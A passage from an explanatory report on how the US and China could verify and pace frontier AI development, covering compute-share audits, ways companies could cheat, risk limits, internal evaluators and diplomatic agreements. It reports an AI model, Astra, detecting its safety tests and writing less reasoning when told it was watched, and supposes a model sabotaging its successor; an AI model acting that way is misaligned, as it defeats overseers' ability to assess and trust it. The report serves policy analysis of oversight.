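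They mark seven points at which a company could cheat, and worry most about two: using someone else's computing and labeling capabilities work as something harmless. They argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure.

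If the goal is to slow a company down, 6 percent is tolerable. Assuming it means 6 percent of the company's total computing, a firm that reports using 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent, still far below 66 percent. The figure is less reassuring if the goal is to prevent a single dangerous run. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days and 10²⁷ in about six months. The 6 percent figure is also the proposers' own estimate.

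### Objections to disclosure and pacing

Limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research doesn't limit the company's total computing. Cutting that share from 66 to 20 percent leaves the research with 30 percent of the computing it had. If the company's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the world, the research would regain its original amount of computing in about 15 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total as well.

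In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had listed rougher options, such as making companies use at least 70 percent of their computing for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they would have to publish. Because of the publication rule, regulators would not have to decide what counts as safety research, since a company gains little from improving its models if competitors can read how it did so. The group noted that most of the extra time gained from a fixed share would come while AI is still relatively weak, with less at the later stages, when it thinks time matters most. A company could also get around the customer quota by having an outside firm use its models to produce training data and send it back.

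Others doubt the whole approach. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September discussion, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure where the frontier of AI is, which makes it hard to say whether pacing is working. The speakers also said that much depends on METR, one of the few organizations that companies trust to evaluate their models, and concluded that no arrangement would last without legislation. NIPP, an American defense think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI like weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because it sees AI as a general technology in which countries compete over chips, energy and talent. That objection applies more strongly to a cap on AI in general than to a rule on very large training runs, which inspectors can count.

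The reports would also cover only companies that auditors can enter, so they would not reveal a hidden site. A foreign government would have to trust American auditors. IFP, another American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's help. This avoids bargaining over access, as American satellites did with the Krasnoyarsk radar, but outside observers would learn much less than auditors about what the chips are doing.

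### Rules about what models and companies do

Governments could also regulate dangerous behavior directly instead of restricting chips and training, which are crude proxies for it. This would stop far less harmless work. The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk ideal if regulators could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, which would have to stay below a maximum. If a model began to sabotage its successor, the rule would push the company to withdraw that model, whereas a cap on computing would only slow everything down. In the group's example, each company is allowed a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach about 40 percent in 17 months, which the group compares with 75 percent at full speed. The group admits that a hostile government could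 abuse these subjective judgments and that companies would put pressure on the assessors.

The commitments of September 2026 were of this kind. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then global coordination. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Later that month President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a one-page accord. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator of binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. No company can violate an accord worded that way.

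Evaluators inside AI companies can shorten detection and response. In the invented treaty on power grids, an evaluator who noticed the attack within a day and could stop the company within another day would raise the margin from −21 days to zero. That assumes every company that matters, including a hostile state's companies, has evaluators with the authority to stop the work.

It also assumes that they can tell when a model is dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in about half of the safety tests on OpenAI's Astra, the model could tell that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Tests that cap an agent's computing can also understate its ability, as UK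 AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows.

Inspectors cannot measure what an AI model will do in the way they could measure missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had two missiles with the same first stage, only one of which was illegal. Inspectors could settle such questions by measurement. A rule about a model's behavior takes effect only once the model exists, which may be too late, while a rule about an early step applies before then.

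### Why would the leader sign?

Any of these rules would disadvantage the leading country more than the one behind it. Daley writes that if the first to build very advanced AI gains a lasting advantage, advance warning to its rival weakens that advantage, so the follower would welcome monitoring and the leader would have no reason to join. Monitoring would also show the follower how the leader works. If the United States adopted rules alone, it would avoid this exposure but might let China catch up.

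ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would shrink the American lead less than it seems. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not train on American models' output, copy proven methods or buy older data cheaply. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow. Delaying public releases might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from.

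A limit on research computing would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a 13-month lead. If the lead depends on the logarithm of that ratio, cutting American research computing to 30 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would reduce the ratio to about five and the lead to about seven months. Chinese companies would then close part of the remaining gap by following the American ones. The United States would probably stay ahead, but not by enough to satisfy a government that wants the largest possible lead.

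Under this argument, the leader has less to fear from slowing down, but its reason to slow down has to be the danger, and the two governments see that danger differently. Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers and companies think self-improving AI is a long way off, partly because they have fewer chips. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders and threats to social stability, and Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap.

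### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

The American government rejects limits on its own developers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks said China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Harack and the scholars working on verification, however, think it could make an agreement politically feasible. But in an October poll cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

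Washington's existing limits on early steps apply to its rival, China. The November rule on rented chips targets computing power that ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the American side again said it would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing could see a treaty that capped chips as another form of the same policy.

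The American and Chinese governments both prefer to act late in development, when a company releases a model. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release to everyone and which only to approved users. China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, and already makes companies register and test most new public models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing testing methods, which would expose much less than inspections.

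So far the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September they set up a dialogue that was to meet by November. They also set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included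 this.

An incident channel could shorten response time after an accident. If a government discovered that its own country's agents had carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it could now call the other side at once. But the channel works only if the responsible side chooses to report the incident, so it gives no warning of a deliberate breach.
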